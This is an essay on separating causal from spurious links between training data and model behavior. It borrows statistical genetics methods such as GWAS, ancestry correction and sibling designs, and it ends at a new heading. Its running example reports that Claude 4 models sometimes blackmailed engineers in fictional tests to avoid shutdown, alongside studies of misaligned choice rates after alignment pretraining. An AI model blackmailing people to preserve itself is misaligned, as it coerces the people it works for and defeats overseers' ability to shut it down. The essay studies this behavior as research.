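# Separating causal from spurious links between training data and model behavior: what statistical genetics offers

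## Background: the shared problem in genetics and in model training

Training data attribution is the study of how much particular training documents contributed to a model's behavior. Statistical geneticists similarly study which differences in DNA contribute to differences between people in traits such as height or disease risk. In both fields, correlations are easy to find, but it is hard to establish which ones are causal. A document can appear in the training data of every badly behaved model without causing the bad behavior, and a stretch of DNA can be more common among tall people without affecting height. Since about 2005, geneticists have run large studies of this problem and developed several designs for telling causal links from spurious ones.

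One example in AI is whether stories about hostile AI make a language model act badly. In tests with fictional scenarios, models of Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had left a gap and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They think it "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. That is plausible, but a web-scale corpus also contains forum arguments about AI takeover, research papers on deceptive models, and much writing about humans who lie to keep their jobs. Any of these could have caused the behavior, while the stories were merely present in the same corpus.

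Anthropic's researchers tested the idea by adding text. They trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of new fiction about well-behaved AIs, and misbehavior fell. A larger dataset that combined such fiction with documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that the new text changed the model. It is much weaker evidence that the old stories caused the misbehavior, because the researchers didn't remove them, and new text could reduce misbehavior that had another cause.

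Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of one corpus, then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned. The model trained on the ordinary corpus picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained on a corpus from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9.3% of the pretraining data. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, at roughly 1% of the training text, raised the rate to 51%, and adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had generated no matching documents, the rate was 40% with or without the misbehaving-AI documents, but filtering lowered it to 22%.

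So discussion of AI seems to matter in these models. But the blocklist caught AI discussion of every sort, so we can't tell from the fall from 45% to 31% whether stories in particular matter. Each figure also comes from a single training run, because a run used about 20,000 hours of computing time on the H100, a high-end AI chip.

The effect may not survive further training either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs of a model the size of o4-mini, one with the well-behaved documents from Tice and colleagues, one with the misbehaving documents and one with neither. After training on reasoning tasks, the models still ranked in the expected order on the original scenario questions, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two document-trained models scored about the same, and on tests of autonomous work the three averages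 did not differ significantly. The question about hostile-AI stories therefore remains open, partly because it has no single answer unless it specifies the test, the further training and the comparison.

### The causal effect of data

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition that forces these choices into the open. They start from the training recipe, meaning everything controllable that goes into a run: the data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the random seeds. Take a fixed recipe and a measured behavior *y*. The causal effect of a body of data is then

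τ = E[*y*(with the data)] − E[*y*(without the data)],

with the rest of the recipe the same on both sides. The two quantities *y*(with) and *y*(without) are called potential outcomes, a notation that both König and colleagues and geneticists trace to the statistician Donald Rubin's work of 1974. They are the results that the recipe would give under each condition. Any single run reveals only one of them, so nobody ever observes the difference for that run, and a researcher has to estimate it by comparing runs.

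The notation is useful mainly because it separates this comparison from whatever comparison the logs contain. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model may then have a lower average score than the smaller one, even though it would do better on any given query. They also apply the notation to pretraining, with the mixture of sources in the corpus as the treatment and later performance as the outcome.

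The E in the formula stands for an average over the randomness of training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that one dataset can yield different models, since the initial weights and the grouping of examples into batches vary from run to run. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a run on a dataset *S* as

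*f*(*S*, ξ) = *F*(*S*) + ε(*S*, ξ),

where ξ is the randomness of that run, *F*(*S*) is the average output over all such randomness, and ε is what remains, with mean zero. In these terms τ is the difference between two values of *F*.

Suppose five runs with the hostile-AI stories score 41, 44, 45, 46 and 49% on a misbehavior test, and five runs without them score 40, 42, 43, 44 and 46%. The means are 45 and 43, so the estimate of τ is 2 percentage points. A researcher who did only one run of each kind might have found an estimate anywhere from −5 to +9 points.

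König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe, which leaves only uncontrollable variation to average over. Attribution researchers usually average over seeds as well, because an effect that appears under only one seed is of little interest. Holding the rest of the recipe fixed then means using the same architecture, settings and other data in both conditions, and drawing the seeds in the same way.

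The average can also hide large effects on individual runs. A document that made half of all runs much worse and the other half much better would have a τ of about zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues look for training examples that change the spread of outcomes across runs while leaving the mean roughly unchanged.

"Without the data" also needs to be defined. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents removed by their blocklist with others to keep the corpus the same size, so the training data for their filtered and ordinary models differ in the documents added as well as those removed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an attribution claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the behavior, the change to the data and the training process that turns the change into a new model. They tested this on a simple image classifier for which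 they could compute the answers accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one extra weight, and the orders moved further apart as the change in weight varied. Approximation error could not explain the difference, which arose because removing an example and reweighting it are different changes to the data.

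Another ambiguity concerns time. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, distinguishes what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and retrained from how each example contributed to one particular finished model. The definition of τ above averages over runs, so it addresses the first question.

### Retraining as the ideal test

By this definition, we could measure τ by training many models with the document and many without it, then comparing the averages. Doing this for one document at a time is called leave-one-out retraining. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as the target that influence functions, the best-known family of gradient-based influence scores, were meant to approximate without the retraining.

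This target is imperfect. If a corpus contains two copies of a story, deleting either one may not change the model's behavior, while deleting both changes it a good deal. The definition covers this case because "the data" can be a group of any size. Deng and colleagues list attribution to single tokens, concepts, documents, groups of documents and entire domains. However, there are far more possible groups than documents.

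Even the simplest version is impractical at scale. Tice and colleagues generated about 14.9 million synthetic documents for their study. Retraining once without each document, at 20,000 H100 hours per run, would take about 300 billion hours, or about 34 million years on a single chip. That would give only one seed per document, for models that the team describes as well behind the frontier. According to König and colleagues, a frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of chips to train, and developers make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once.

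The compute needed for retraining also limits how well anyone can check less compute-intensive methods. The standard check compares an attribution method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on many random subsets of the data, often with five or more seeds for each subset. Vary and colleagues found ways to match the usual five-seed accuracy with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings, but they tested them on a small image classifier and two language models, BERT and GPT-2, that are tiny by current standards.

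### What a genome-wide association study estimates

Geneticists cannot rerun a person's life with and without a particular piece of DNA, so they compare different people instead. The basic vocabulary for these comparisons is small.

A person's genome comes in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. Any two people have the same DNA letters at nearly all positions. A *variant* is a place where people differ. The most common kind is a difference in a single letter, where some people have an A, for example, and others have a G. These alternative versions are called *alleles*. A person has two copies of each position, so their *allele count*, the number of copies of the rarer allele they carry, is zero, one or two. A *trait* is any measurable characteristic or outcome, such as height, blood pressure or years of schooling.

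Each parent passes on one of their two alleles at random, with equal probability. If the mother has an allele count of 1 and the father a count of 0, each of their children has an even chance of having a count of 0 or 1.

In *Social-Science Genomics*, Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues define genetic effects using the same potential outcomes framework that König and colleagues use for training recipes. They imagine changing one person's genotype at conception while leaving everyone else's the same, and define the causal effect as the resulting change in the trait, averaged over the population. This definition includes indirect effects, so a variant that alters a person's taste for certain foods, and through diet their weight, has a causal effect on weight.

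A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, looks for such effects by taking the variants one at a time and fitting a line:

*y* = *a* + β*x* + *e*.

Here *y* is the trait, *x* is the allele count at one variant, *a* is a constant and *e* is everything else about the person that affects the trait. The slope β is the average difference in the trait associated with one more copy of the allele. If people with no copies averaged 170.0 cm in height, people with one copy 170.3 cm and people with two copies 170.6 cm, β would be 0.3 cm. Researchers usually add control variables, and they repeat the fit for each variant.

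Ideally, one equation would include all the variants, so that each slope accounted for the effects of the others. But a typical genotyping array measures about a million variants, usually more than the number of people in the sample, and some variants are perfectly correlated with each other, so infinitely many sets of slopes would fit equally well. Testing one variant at a time avoids this problem, but each β then also reflects the effects of variants that people tend to inherit along with the one being tested. This correlation between variants is called linkage disequilibrium.

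A million tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives even if no variant had any effect. Geneticists therefore require a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Most effects are also tiny. The variants most strongly associated with educational attainment each account for around 0.02% of the differences between people, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that an 80% chance of detecting one requires a sample of about 200,000. The strongest associations with body mass index require about 13,000.

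The slope β is not necessarily a causal effect. A well-known hypothetical study compares chopstick users, all of Asian ancestry, with people from another population. Every variant that happens to differ in frequency between the groups will appear to influence chopstick use. Geneticists call this problem population stratification, and a larger sample does not remove it. β can be interpreted causally only if the allele count is effectively random with respect to *e*. The best candidate for the source of that randomness is inheritance, since a child receives one of each parent's two copies at random.

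### How the two problems correspond

The shared notation suggests a translation from one field to the other. Benjamin and colleagues write about people and König and colleagues about models, so the table is an analogy based on their definitions. No published paper appears to carry out the whole translation.

| In genetics | In model training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Training run | Studies can enrol hundreds of thousands of people but can rarely afford more than a few large runs |
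| Variant | Document, or group of documents | The experimenter decides what counts as a group |
| Allele count (0, 1 or 2) | Number of exposures to the document | Exposures have no ceiling, and their timing matters |
| Trait | Measured behavior, such as the share of misaligned choices | The experimenter can measure one model on as many tests as desired |
| Random inheritance, given the parents | Coin-flip inclusion of documents | The experimenter sets the odds and can flip separately for each document |

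In the study by Tice and colleagues, the closest analogue to a genetic variant is the whole set of synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, which one training run received and another did not. They did not randomly assign individual documents to runs, so the experiment can estimate the effect of the set but not of each document in it.

There is some reason to doubt the third row. A GWAS assumes that the second copy of an allele adds as much as the first, which seems to be nearly true for most complex traits. Benjamin and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 traits in which departures from that rule explained less than 1% of the variation in each trait, while linear effects explained an average of 21.9%. There is no comparable evidence for documents. A model's hundredth exposure to a story might have far less effect than its first, or repeated exposures might have no effect until there are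 enough of them.

### Runs as observations, documents as observations

"Sample size" can mean two quite different things in model training, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In work *across runs*, each training run is one observation. Let *x* be 1 if the run's data include the document and 0 if they don't, and let *y* be the finished model's behavior. The GWAS equation then applies unchanged, with runs in place of people. If a coin flip decided whether each run got the document, β estimates the document's causal effect. If the experimenter also flipped coins for other documents, β estimates that effect averaged over the various selections of those others. This orientation suits the question about blackmail because a tendency to blackmail is a property of the whole model.

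The weakness is that there are few runs. By a textbook rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between seeds (one standard deviation) requires about 16 runs per condition. A difference a tenth of that size requires about 1,600. With the compute Tice and colleagues used per run, the first experiment would take around 640,000 H100 hours and the second around 64 million.

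In work *within a run*, each document is one observation. The treatment *x* is whether the document was in the training set, and the outcome *y* is measured on the same document. The outcome is typically the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the text. König and colleagues describe the standard use as measuring memorization by comparing the loss on documents the model trained on with the loss on similar documents it did not train on. One run supplies millions of observations, so statistical precision is not much of a concern.

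Comparing documents the model was trained on with held-out documents isolates the effect of training only if the two groups are otherwise alike. They might not be if, for example, someone removed duplicates more thoroughly from one group than from the other. Random assignment would address that problem but not interference, in which the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Interference arises because all the documents share one set of parameters, so training on one document alters the model's predictions for the rest, including the held-out ones. König and colleagues note that this threat has received little discussion, and that the comparison yields an average effect over many documents and cannot quantify the effect of any particular one.

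The approach also works only where each document has its own outcome. A model has one blackmail rate, and training it on ten million documents does not turn that rate into ten million observations. The closest genetic analogy would be a single person whose million variants each had their own tiny trait, all developing in the same body. Genetics has interference too, since a parent's or sibling's genes can affect a person's upbringing, but the people in a sample do not share a body. Separate training runs do not share parameters either, so interference is much less of a concern across runs.

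### Where training differs from inheritance

The largest difference between genetics and model training favors the model developer, who can include any document in any training run. Researchers cannot assign genomes to people, so geneticists rely on random inheritance at conception, which passes on neighboring variants largely in blocks. A developer can put two documents that always occur together on the web into separate runs, if someone is prepared to pay for the runs.

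Model training, however, has far more candidate causes per observation than genetics does. A GWAS may have a million variants and several hundred thousand people, so the variants outnumber the people by a few to one. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues averaged a little over 700 tokens. At that length, their 500-billion-token pretraining corpus would contain nearly 700 million documents, but they had only four main runs. Testing documents one at a time does not solve this problem, because with four runs a vast number of documents appear in exactly the same runs, and no regression can separate their effects.

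A person's genetic variants are all present from conception, so an allele count does not need to record timing. A model, however, is trained on its documents one batch after another, and *Position* states that data from later in training have more influence on behavior. The evidence from Tice and colleagues fits this. In one variant of their experiment, they added the documents about well-behaved AIs only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as much synthetic text as in the model that received it throughout. After identical further training, the model that received the documents late chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that received them throughout. With one run of each, the two-point gap could easily be noise, but ten times as much synthetic text made very little difference.

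## Confounded correlations across populations, models and facts

A confounder is something that affects both a supposed cause and an outcome, so that the two correlate even if neither affects the other. In the chopstick study, the confounder is ancestry, which correlates with both a person's alleles and whether they use chopsticks. Geneticists usually try to remove this confounding by statistical adjustment, with mixed results. Studies that compare finished language models, or different facts within one model, have the same weakness and usually far less data to correct it with.

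### A false association in numbers

Suppose two populations, A and B, are the same size, and a genetic variant has no effect on some trait. The variant has a frequency of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, so people carry an average of 1.6 copies in A and 0.4 in B. The trait averages 6 units higher in A for an unrelated reason, such as diet.

Suppose a geneticist pools the two populations and fits the GWAS line. The slope is the covariance of allele count and trait, divided by the variance of allele count. The two populations lie 0.6 above and below the overall mean count, and 3 units above and below the overall mean of the trait, so the covariance is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The variance has a part within each population, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a part between them, 0.6² = 0.36. So

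β = 1.8 / (0.32 + 0.36) = 1.8 / 0.68 ≈ 2.65.

The estimated effect is 2.65 units per copy of the allele, even though the allele does not affect the trait. If the trait has a standard deviation of 6 units within each population, a sample of about 250 people is typically enough for this association to pass the strict GWAS significance threshold.

The slope is zero within each population, so controlling for population membership would solve the problem here. Real samples are harder because ancestry varies continuously and nobody has a complete list of the groups that matter.

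Small differences in frequency matter too. With frequencies of 0.51 and 0.49, the false slope is only 0.12, which few studies could detect. But these errors are all in the same direction, since whichever allele is more common in population A will appear to raise the trait. They therefore accumulate in a *polygenic score*, which predicts a person's trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants. Each such variant adds 0.0048 units to the predicted gap between the populations (0.12 times the difference of 0.04 in average allele count), so a thousand of them add 4.8 units. Most of the 6-unit difference would then seem to be genetic, even though none of the variants in the score affects the trait.

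### How geneticists adjust for ancestry

The most common correction uses principal components. Researchers compute, from the genotypes alone, the directions along which the people in the sample differ most. They then add each person's position along the first ten or so directions to the regression as control variables. In the example above, the first component would separate A from B almost perfectly, given enough variants, and the slope would drop to about zero.

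A mixed model instead adds a term for a person's whole genetic background:

*y* = *a* + β*x* + *g* + *e*.

Here *g* is a random quantity whose values are more similar for people who are more closely related. A relatedness matrix, with one entry for every pair of people in the sample, specifies how similar those values are. Because the model already accounts for the resemblance between relatives, it gives little weight to an association that only reflects one large group of distant relatives being taller than another.

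LD score regression is mainly a diagnostic. A variant's LD score measures how strongly it correlates with its neighbors (the linkage disequilibrium described earlier). A variant with a high score is more likely to be correlated with a neighbor that affects the trait, so its estimated effect should tend to be larger. But stratification should inflate the estimates by about the same amount whatever the score. If researchers plot squared effect estimates against LD scores, the slope of the line should reflect real effects and the intercept should reflect stratification.

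All of these methods make assumptions about the structure of the confounding. Principal components correct only for the directions included in the analysis, and a small sample may not reveal the relevant ones. The mixed model works to the extent that similarity in environment tracks overall relatedness. LD score regression assumes that differences between populations are uncorrelated with LD scores. None of these methods fully corrects for confounding within families, which arises, for example, when parents' genes affect the home in which they raise their children.

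### The case of height in Europe

Northern Europeans are on average taller than southern Europeans. From 2012 on, a series of papers argued that natural selection was part of the reason. Most of them took their effect estimates from the GIANT consortium, which by 2014 had combined 79 height studies covering about 253,000 people. Each study made its own correction for principal components. Polygenic scores built from these estimates rose from south to north by more than random drift in allele frequencies could explain. A study of siblings appeared to confirm the result, and that design should be immune to stratification. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) notes that one analysis reported a *p*-value of 10⁻⁷⁴.

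Two teams repeated the work with data from the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British residents, using mainly the roughly 337,000 unrelated participants of British ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found no north–south gradient with any of four sets of UK Biobank estimates. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) also examined a measure of whether each allele has become more common in Britain over the last few thousand years. With the GIANT estimates, this measure correlated weakly but significantly with the strength of a variant's association with height (0.078, *p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵). With the UK Biobank estimates, the correlation was about 0.01 in magnitude and not significant.

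The two datasets agree very well variant by variant. Sohail and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation between them at 0.94. The differences are small but systematic. For each variant, Berg and colleagues compared the difference between the two effect estimates with the difference in allele frequency between Britain and Tuscany. Alleles more common in Britain tended to have more height-increasing estimates in GIANT. This pattern accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the differences, but a polygenic score adds it up over many variants.

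Berg and colleagues reran the UK Biobank analysis with no correction for ancestry, and the gradient still did not appear, so better correction does not explain why it was missing. They attribute its absence to the sample, which was much more homogeneous than GIANT's. When they used mixed-model estimates from everyone of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, faint signs of selection came back, even though most of the participants were the same people. The mixed model had not fully corrected for ancestry in this more varied sample.

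Earlier researchers had also misinterpreted LD score regression. They found a positive slope in an analysis of this kind and took it as evidence of selection, because they assumed that stratification affects only the intercept. Berg and colleagues found that differences in allele frequency between populations grow with LD score, so stratification can affect the slope too. The differences probably grow because natural selection against a harmful mutation also removes the DNA around it, which makes frequencies drift faster where variants are strongly linked.

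The released sibling estimates contained a computational error that reintroduced stratification. The corrected estimates showed no consistent sign of selection. The sibling design was sound, but its results had appeared to agree with GIANT's only because two separate failures happened to bias them in the same direction.

There may well have been selection for height, but the evidence is far weaker than it looked in 2018. Sohail and colleagues still found a north–south difference, though a weaker one, when they used only variants that passed the strict significance threshold. A later and larger sibling analysis, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, reports a correlation of 0.012 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.020) between height associations and the measure of recent selection, compared with 0.022 from ordinary population estimates.

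I take the most relevant part for data attribution to be the contrast between single variants and sums.

Strong individual associations held up across datasets, but conclusions based on adding up thousands of weak ones did not. Similarly, an attribution method could be right about the ten most influential documents but wrong about the combined effect of a million stories about AI, if each story's tiny score is slightly biased in the same direction.

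### Correlations across released models

Language models also form populations, because models from one developer share data, code and fine-tuning practices. This matters for what König and colleagues call the observational approach, in which researchers treat each published model as one observation, without training any themselves, and look for features of the training recipe that correlate with some behavior.

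The arithmetic of stratification applies directly to models. Suppose eight of developer A's ten models had an archive of hostile-AI stories in their training data, compared with two of developer B's ten. Suppose also that A's models blackmail 6 percentage points more often, purely because of how A fine-tunes them. Even if the archive has no effect, models trained on it will then blackmail 3.6 percentage points more often than the others.

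König and colleagues' main example of a confounder is calendar time. Newer models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but this may not be due to their architectures alone, because developers have also changed their training data over the same years, increasingly toward the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They took 56 base models, meaning models without chat or instruction tuning, and split them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. They then fitted

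*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, *c*ₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, ε is noise, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is thus the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Because models in a family resemble each other, the team computed its standard errors by treating each family as a group.

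They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 mathematics problems for the other. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

The team ran two further checks to see whether fine-tuning had erased a real difference between the models. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over the same models without it, similar to the gap between old and new models. Giving all the models more of the same training removed that advantage. In the second, newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks in their usual format, but gained one when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which makes leaked test answers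 an unlikely explanation. The checks show that practice on the task is enough to produce the gap. They don't quite prove that it did, since heavy fine-tuning could also close a gap with another cause, but practice is a good explanation, and architecture looks much less important than the raw comparison suggested.

The original regressions explained over 90% of the variation in scores, but this good fit did not prevent bias. Benjamin and colleagues repeat an old warning from the economist Goldberger that misspecified models give biased estimates but "not necessarily bad fits".

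Giving every model the same training is an intervention, and few confounders allow such an easy one. König and colleagues point out that scores after fine-tuning measure how well a model adapts to a task rather than what pretraining alone taught it. For some purposes, adaptation is the better thing to measure. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same-training approach to 61 models and found that model rankings, which had differed a lot between benchmarks, agreed much better across all 24 benchmarks tested.

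Ordinary adjustment requires data on the confounder, and König and colleagues are pessimistic about getting it. Developers of proprietary models often keep even the number of parameters secret, and many developers who release their models' weights don't disclose the mixture of training data. Some studies use a model's loss on each type of text in place of the missing proportions, which introduces a new source of error. There are also few large, well-documented models, while a data mixture can have thousands of proportions. Researchers therefore leave most of the recipe out of their analyses and assume a simple form for the rest.

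Publication adds a different bias. Some developers test many private variants of a model and publish the best score, so their recipes look better than they are. Even an unconfounded estimate would be an average over model families. The effect of a data source can depend on the rest of the recipe, so an average effect of +2 points may not hold for any actual model. König and colleagues cite cases in which conclusions about data selection reversed when other training settings changed.

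All of these problems would affect a survey of hostile-AI stories. Newer corpora presumably contain more writing of every kind about AI, because people have written much more of it since chatbots became popular. Newer models are also better at carrying out plans and have had different safety training. If blackmail were more common among models with more AI fiction in their data, we would learn very little about whether the fiction caused it.

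### Could model family trees stand in for relatedness?

Because model families cause the confounding, one could borrow the mixed model and its relatedness matrix from statistical genetics. Researchers have already used methods from genetics to measure how closely language models are related, though apparently not to correct for this confounding.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare models by their outputs. They treat a prompt as a gene, the short text that follows it as an allele, and a model as a population with its own allele frequencies. (This differs from the translation used so far, in which documents correspond to variants and training runs to people.) The similarity of two models is

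*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √[Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² · Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²],

where *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the probability that the first model continues prompt *g* with text *a*, and each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. *S* is 1 when two models have identical probabilities and 0 when they never give the same continuation. With 128 prompts and 32 samples of each, the team built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models that largely matched the known relationships.

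Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM DNA* that PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of each continuation when two models divide text into tokens differently. They instead collect whole responses to 600 prompts, convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and compress each model's vectors into one short vector. Their tree covers 305 models.

Technically, either method could supply the matrix. *S* is the cosine of the angle between two lists of probabilities, so a table of *S* for every pair of models has the mathematical properties a mixed model requires. The mixed model would then account for similar behavior among close relatives and discount any association that only separates one family from another. In the example of the two developers, most of the false 3.6-point effect should disappear.

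Geneticists compute relatedness from DNA, which is fixed before the trait develops, but similarity between models' outputs arises after training, and the document under study may have contributed to it. If hostile-AI stories changed how models write as well as how they behave, models trained on the stories would look related for that reason, and adjusting for relatedness would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

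A worse difficulty is that correcting for model family may leave no variation to compare. A corrected GWAS uses the variance in allele count within populations, which was almost half the total (0.32 out of 0.68) at the variant in the numerical example. But many models in a family are fine-tuned from the same base model, so a pretraining document is present in all of them or in none. After the correction, these models provide no information about the document's effect, however many of them there are. The remaining variation is between base models, where most of the confounding is.

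Family trees would also miss influences that different families share. Wu and colleagues report that their tree partly follows release dates, so adjusting for it might remove some of the effect of calendar time. The adjustment would not reliably account for a benchmark or a safety technique that every developer adopted in the same year. A model can also learn from the outputs of an unrelated model, which gives it something like a second line of ancestry that a tree can't represent. I expect a relatedness matrix to be useful for getting accurate error bars, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did by grouping models by family, but much less useful for establishing causes.

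### Facts that appear often

Other studies compare facts within one model instead of comparing models. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-like models were better at simple arithmetic when the numbers appeared more often in the training data. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a trivia question more accurately when more of the pretraining documents were relevant to the question.

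Repetition very likely helps a model learn, but frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes sums with them easier. Questions about much-discussed people and places have answers that are easier to guess. Either difference could produce some of the correlation between how often a fact appears in training data and how accurately a model answers questions about it.

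Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to remove such confounding without retraining. They began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Given the graph, a standard rule identifies a set of confounders *Z* to adjust for. The effect of *X* on *Y* then follows from

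P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*),

where do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* rather than merely observing it, and the sum runs over the values *z*. In words, compare cases only with others that have the same value of the confounder, then average over those values. Applied to the two populations above, with *Z* as population, it gives the correct answer of zero.

One of their hypotheses was that a model asked about a subject names whatever term appears with that subject most often. Among the companies they considered, Apple appeared with the web browser Safari most often, in 269 sentences, followed by Google with 256. For the same subject and prompt, they compared how often a model predicted the most frequent term with how often it predicted the second most frequent. To catch models whose answers didn't depend on the question, they included some prompts with a different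 meaning, such as one about the company to which Safari was sold. The confounder was the number of sentences in which the subject and term appeared together, grouped into five ranges.

When a word appeared with the subject more often than any other word did, this raised the rate at which BERT-base predicted it by an estimated 19 percentage points. The estimated effect was 12 points for a word that often appeared with a particular phrasing, whatever the subject, and 3 points for the presence of the exact sentence in the training data. For a larger version of BERT, the estimates were 20, 9 and 4 points.

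The 19-point estimate is reliable only if every common cause of the frequency and the prediction is in the graph and properly measured. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and leave to future work an analysis of how much a hidden confounder could change the results. They control only roughly even for the confounder they did measure. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but the adjustment treats these counts as equal because both fall in the top range, which starts at 1,000. The formula for this hypothesis also leaves out whether the fact is true, even though truth makes a pair more frequent and makes a well-informed model more likely to give that answer.

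The team also tested 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. This helps rule out luck in one training run but not confounding, because all 25 had the same training data and would share any bias that came from it. Recruiting more chopstick users would not help the geneticist for the same reason. A better check would be to remove some of the sentences and retrain.

### Tests that detect a document's date

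Confounding can be just as serious when the question is only whether a document was in the training data. Membership inference tests are meant to determine this from a model's outputs, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. These tests matter in copyright disputes, and an attribution study might use one when the developer has not published the corpus.

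Min-K% Prob, a well-known test for whether a passage was in a model's training data, looks at the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the test classifies the passage as training data. It reached an AUC of about 0.7 on Wikipedia text from before and after 2023, using models whose training data ended before then. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so random guessing would score 0.5.

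An article's date affects whether it was available for training, but also its topics and style, and so how predictable it is to an older model. In 2024, Maini, Jia and colleagues separated these effects in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training text and a comparable held-out set. When the training and held-out Wikipedia passages both came from this source, and so from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

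In their next and most convincing experiment, they replaced the pre-2023 articles with held-out Wikipedia passages of similar age and compared these with the post-2023 articles. The models had trained on neither group, so there was no membership to detect. The AUC was again about 0.7, because the test had been distinguishing old text from new text.

Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection at once, such as an author's books, for use in training by comparing it with unpublished text by the same author. This worked on every part of the Pythia corpus they tried, with no false alarms when both collections were held-out text. The two collections must be alike in everything except their use in training. But an author's unpublished drafts may be rougher than the published books, which would bring back a milder form of the same problem.

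### When a correlation is good enough

Observational studies are still useful. They cost little, because other people have already paid for the training. They also compare released, full-size models, whereas an experiment on small models, as König and colleagues stress, leaves open whether the result holds for large ones. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, confounding in the first and small scale in the second, so a result that appears in both is more credible than a result from either alone.

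Correlations can also predict well without being causal. According to Benjamin and colleagues, polygenic scores account for about 45% of the variation in height and 15% of the variation in educational attainment among people of European ancestry. Barton and colleagues note that when a score is used to recommend more frequent medical checkups, confounding may not matter much as long as the score predicts well. For language models, Yax and colleagues report that similarity between models' outputs predicts their benchmark scores, using about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU. They fitted each prediction on all model families except one and tested it on the family left out, which is a sensible precaution when related models score alike.

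Predictions of this sort tend to fail when the population changes. Polygenic scores are often much less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original sample. Such predictions can also fail when someone acts on them. In the example of the two developers, knowing that a model had trained on the archive of hostile-AI stories would help a customer guess that it was one of developer A's models and therefore more likely to blackmail. But if A left the archive out of its next training run, the blackmail rate would stay the same.

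## Telling apart documents that occur together

Candidate causes still correlate with each other after a correction for ancestry or model family. A variant that doesn't affect height can be strongly associated with it because people usually inherit that variant together with one that does. Likewise, a story about a hostile AI tends to enter a corpus along with its reprints, reviews and forum threads, and any of these might explain the model's behavior. Geneticists use statistical methods called fine-mapping to work out which of several correlated variants is the likely cause. Model developers can also put the documents into different training runs.

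### Why the strongest association may be a neighbor

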